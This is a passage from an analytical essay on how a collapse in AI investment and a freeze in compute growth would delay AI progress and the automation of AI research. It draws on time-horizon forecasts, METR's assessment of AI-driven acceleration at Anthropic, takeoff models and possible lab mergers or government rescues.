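The delay is longer if researchers need more compute to keep improving algorithms. With a fixed number of chips, they can run the same number of experiments each month, but good ideas become harder to find. Suppose compute and algorithms have each been improving 3.5-fold a year, and that with fixed chips algorithms improve by the same absolute amount every year instead of by the same multiple. Algorithms would then improve 3.5-fold over the two-year freeze, as much as they normally would in one year. At the end of the freeze, AI would be a year and a half behind where it would otherwise have been. After compute started growing again, algorithms would take time to regain their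 old pace, so the delay would grow toward two years.

### What studies of time horizons predict

Whitfill and colleagues assumed this stronger dependence on compute when they forecast how long a software task AI could complete. They used OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. If the old trend had continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that level in 2033. The delay was seven years for completing such tasks 80% of the time.

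More demanding milestones are delayed longer because less of the progress toward them happens before compute slows. A bust in 2026 or 2027 would therefore have delayed AI more than the forecast slowdown, which was only a plan for more gradual growth.

They tested one part of their model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were built with nearly the same methods but different amounts of training compute, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. Across the two families, ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times longer. This single relationship fit both families well, though it weakened somewhat for the largest models. If returns do diminish in that way, the delay a slowdown causes for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

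The results are only suggestive, because they cover just two families and most of the horizons were inferred from scores on other tests. The assumption that research labor doesn't limit progress makes little difference, at least with human researchers. In a version of the model that includes OpenAI's staff, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%.

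AI progress in 2026 has made the dates look much too late. The forecast uses measurements of time horizons compiled by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR's data had shown horizons doubling every seven months, but the estimate was down to 4–4.5 months by the time of AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a later forum post, puts growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. In late 2025, AI was roughly six doublings away from month-long tasks. At seven months per doubling, it would reach them in 2029, but at three and a half months it would reach them in the second half of 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plans starts.

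Faster progress does not alone disprove the link between compute and time horizons, since labs might also have started using compute faster. The forum post suggests that recent gains may have come from scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Labs probably could not keep scaling it up quickly for much more than another year. If this explains the gains, progress would then slow again, and the forecast's logic would apply from a higher starting point. But if AI is now doing much of the research, the forecast leaves out the main cause of the acceleration.

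### Has AI research become less dependent on chips?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check that guess.

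Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the growth of Anthropic's training compute did not speed up over this period, so better algorithms must account for the extra progress. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast for total progress to double. If researchers' labor and the compute for experiments also matter equally in finding better algorithms, labor must have become about nine times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, estimates a roughly tenfold increase after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

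If algorithms improve three times as fast and compute grows at its old rate, compute's share of progress falls from half to a quarter. A two-year freeze in compute growth would then delay progress by six months instead of a year, as long as the freeze did not slow algorithmic research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it would. If AI made researchers far more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

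labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Under this formula, tripling the pace requires 7.4 times as much labor if research compute stays fixed, or 4.2 times as much if compute doubles. Allowing for such an increase in compute, Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. That conclusion depends on how much Anthropic really expanded its research compute. Whatever the increase was, the formula implies that a lab that lost half its research compute in a bust would make software progress 27% more slowly.

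Another explanation does not involve help from AI. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that speedup. Anthropic had no such jump until late 2025, so METR may have measured the same change happening later at Anthropic. A one-time gain like this would offer no protection in a bust, because labs get it by using more compute for training.

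OpenAI's data have led to a similar dispute. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the average error, or loss, of 13 OpenAI models when predicting computer code they had not seen before. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forum user, gw (2026), replied in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it finally succeeded, it could apply two years of research and much more compute at once. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, so loss data cannot be used to tell whether nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic.

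Davidson's reading seems about right. Anthropic's progress sped up while its training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the view that extra research labor is nearly useless without extra chips. But compute was still growing rapidly, so nobody has seen what happens when that growth stops. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute could still limit progress to several times today's pace. Some methods may work only in very large models, and researchers would not discover them if training runs stopped getting bigger. METR saw no sign that a serious bottleneck would appear in the next 12 months, but was not confident.

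### Before or after AI takes over the research

The AI Futures Project responded to METR's report by moving its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler methods put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their main model, adjusted to fit METR's findings, puts it in February 2027.

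Their own record is a reason for caution, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now believe it is. Other researchers expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. His median date for full automation was 2040.

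#### A bust before automation

If Lifland and colleagues are right, a bust would have to come almost immediately to delay the automation of AI research by much. If investors stopped funding new projects in early 2027, chips already ordered would keep arriving for months, and companies would finish many half-built data centers. By the time compute stopped growing, AI research might already be automated.

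One lab could lose compute much sooner than the world as a whole. Investors were covering roughly 40% of OpenAI's spending in early 2026. If they had suddenly stopped, OpenAI might have had to give up a similar share of its compute, even while the world's total was rising. The bust would then slow whichever lab was in the lead only if no equally capable competitor took over the chips.

If Erdil's dates are right, there is time for a bust and a full recovery before takeoff. The pace of progress after the freeze would then matter more than the freeze itself. Suppose takeoff would otherwise be ten years away, and compute and algorithms contribute equally. A two-year freeze delays it by one to two years. But if losses make investors so wary that compute grows only half as fast from then on, takeoff is more than 13 years away, or 20 if the rate of algorithmic progress also halves. After the 1840s,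 British investors were reluctant to buy ordinary railway shares for more than a decade.

#### A bust after automation

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of what a bust would do once takeoff has begun. Its takeoff runs from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and lasts 18 months if the labs race. During that time, AI becomes ten times as productive at research. Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. The first row below is Gan's, and the others use the same equations but assume that compute stops growing partway through takeoff.

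| When compute stops growing | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| It never stops | 18 months |
| 12 months after takeoff begins | 19 months |
| 6 months after takeoff begins | 23 months |
| When takeoff begins | 32 months |

Even a compute freeze at the very beginning delays the end of takeoff by only 14 months, because much of the progress comes from AI's growing skill at research. Labs could also run research on chips that customers no longer wanted. In the model, they use half their compute for research. Raising that to three-quarters when compute froze would shorten takeoff from 32 months to about 26. A lab in financial trouble, however, might have to use more of its chips to earn money instead.

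Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not an estimate. The result depends on how much AI research speeds itself up on a fixed number of chips, which researchers dispute. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. In GATE, the number of AI workers is the compute available for running models divided by the compute each worker needs. If a lab's compute is frozen, it can run more AI researchers only by reducing the compute each one needs or by taking chips from customers and experiments. Davidson thinks the evidence makes it more likely that AI progress would keep accelerating under these conditions, but that "it could still go either way".

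A bust may also become less likely once AI can do the research. *The AI investment race* finds that a boom can last only if the technology proves highly productive, and AI that could replace the best researchers clearly would be. But if several labs reached this level around the same time, competition could still push prices so low that some of them couldn't repay their debts.

#### No bust

Compute could depart from its trend even without a crash. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that exponential growth will probably continue until 2030, but lists investor sentiment as a credible reason it might not, along with tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research. Spending could also level off, as JPMorgan expects by early 2028.

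It is hard to judge how much a bust would delay takeoff, because investors are most likely to pull back if AI stops improving or customers find it less useful than they had hoped. In either case, takeoff would have been further away even with unlimited money, so comparing worlds with and without a bust would overstate the delay caused by the bust. The comparison is fairer if the bust starts outside AI, for example with a rise in interest rates or the collapse of a large lender. Such a bust could interrupt AI development when it was going well, and would cause most of the delay itself.

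### Who would hold the compute?

A bust could change who controls AI compute even if the total stayed the same. Suppose five labs each use 8% of the world's compute, two of them fail, and the other three divide their chips equally. Each survivor then has about 13%, an increase of two-thirds. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, a lab would normally gain that much in about five months. If companies outside AI development also gave up chips, and the three survivors ended up with 80% of the total, each would have 3.3 times its original compute, enough to make up for a year without new chips.

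The largest training runs could keep growing for a while during a bust if surviving labs take over other companies' chips. A forecast based on the world's total compute would miss this growth and could put takeoff too late. Consolidation is a one-time gain, though, because a lab cannot use more than all of the existing chips. Clusters in different places are also hard to combine for a single training run, so the survivors might not be able to use all of their new chips in their largest runs.

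Cheap chips could spread compute more widely instead. Renting the 50,000 H200 chips that SpaceX was offering in November 2026 at about $5 an hour each would cost $2.2 billion for a year. At $1 an hour, it would cost about $440 million, which many more start-ups and governments could afford. But newcomers would have to raise the money just after investors had lost heavily on AI. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have profits from older businesses and could buy at the same low prices, so they would probably get most of the chips unless their own commitments had already used up their cash.

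Mergers would concentrate research knowledge as well as chips. Competing labs keep their methods secret, so they often use compute to rediscover what a competitor already knows. A merged lab could combine what both had learned and stop duplicating experiments. Competition authorities are more willing to approve a merger when one of the companies would otherwise close. After the fiber bust, no single company owned most of the national networks until 2017, but a struggling AI lab would have to sell much sooner because its models go out of date so quickly.

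If a bust left fewer labs, they might choose to go more slowly, even though each could go faster. In Gan's model, a lab has a stronger reason to race when it has more competitors, as long as the total danger doesn't depend on the number of labs. If all three labs in the model followed a common rule designed for their joint benefit, takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18. A single company that had bought the other two would have much the same incentive to slow down. But the model covers only three labs, and a merged American company would still have foreign competitors.

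Governments could influence the outcome by deciding whom to rescue and how. An emergency loan would leave a lab's chips with the same owners. If a government instead helped another AI company buy the lab, fewer companies would own chips. The Federal Reserve supported a purchase like this in March 2008, when it lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan buy the failing bank Bear Stearns. A government could also become an owner, as the US did after General Motors went bankrupt in 2009. The Treasury held about 61% of the new company and took more than four years to sell its shares. A government that owned most of an AI lab during takeoff would have a say in how the lab used its compute, including how much went to safety research.

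The case for rescuing AI companies would be weaker than the case for rescuing banks. A bank's failure can cut off credit to other businesses, but a bankrupt data center still has its chips, and its creditors want somebody to use them. A lab could more easily lose its research team, and if its best people left during a long bankruptcy, the new owner might get the chips and trained models without the people who knew how to improve them. This would matter less once AI could do the research itself, because a buyer could then acquire that AI along with the chips.
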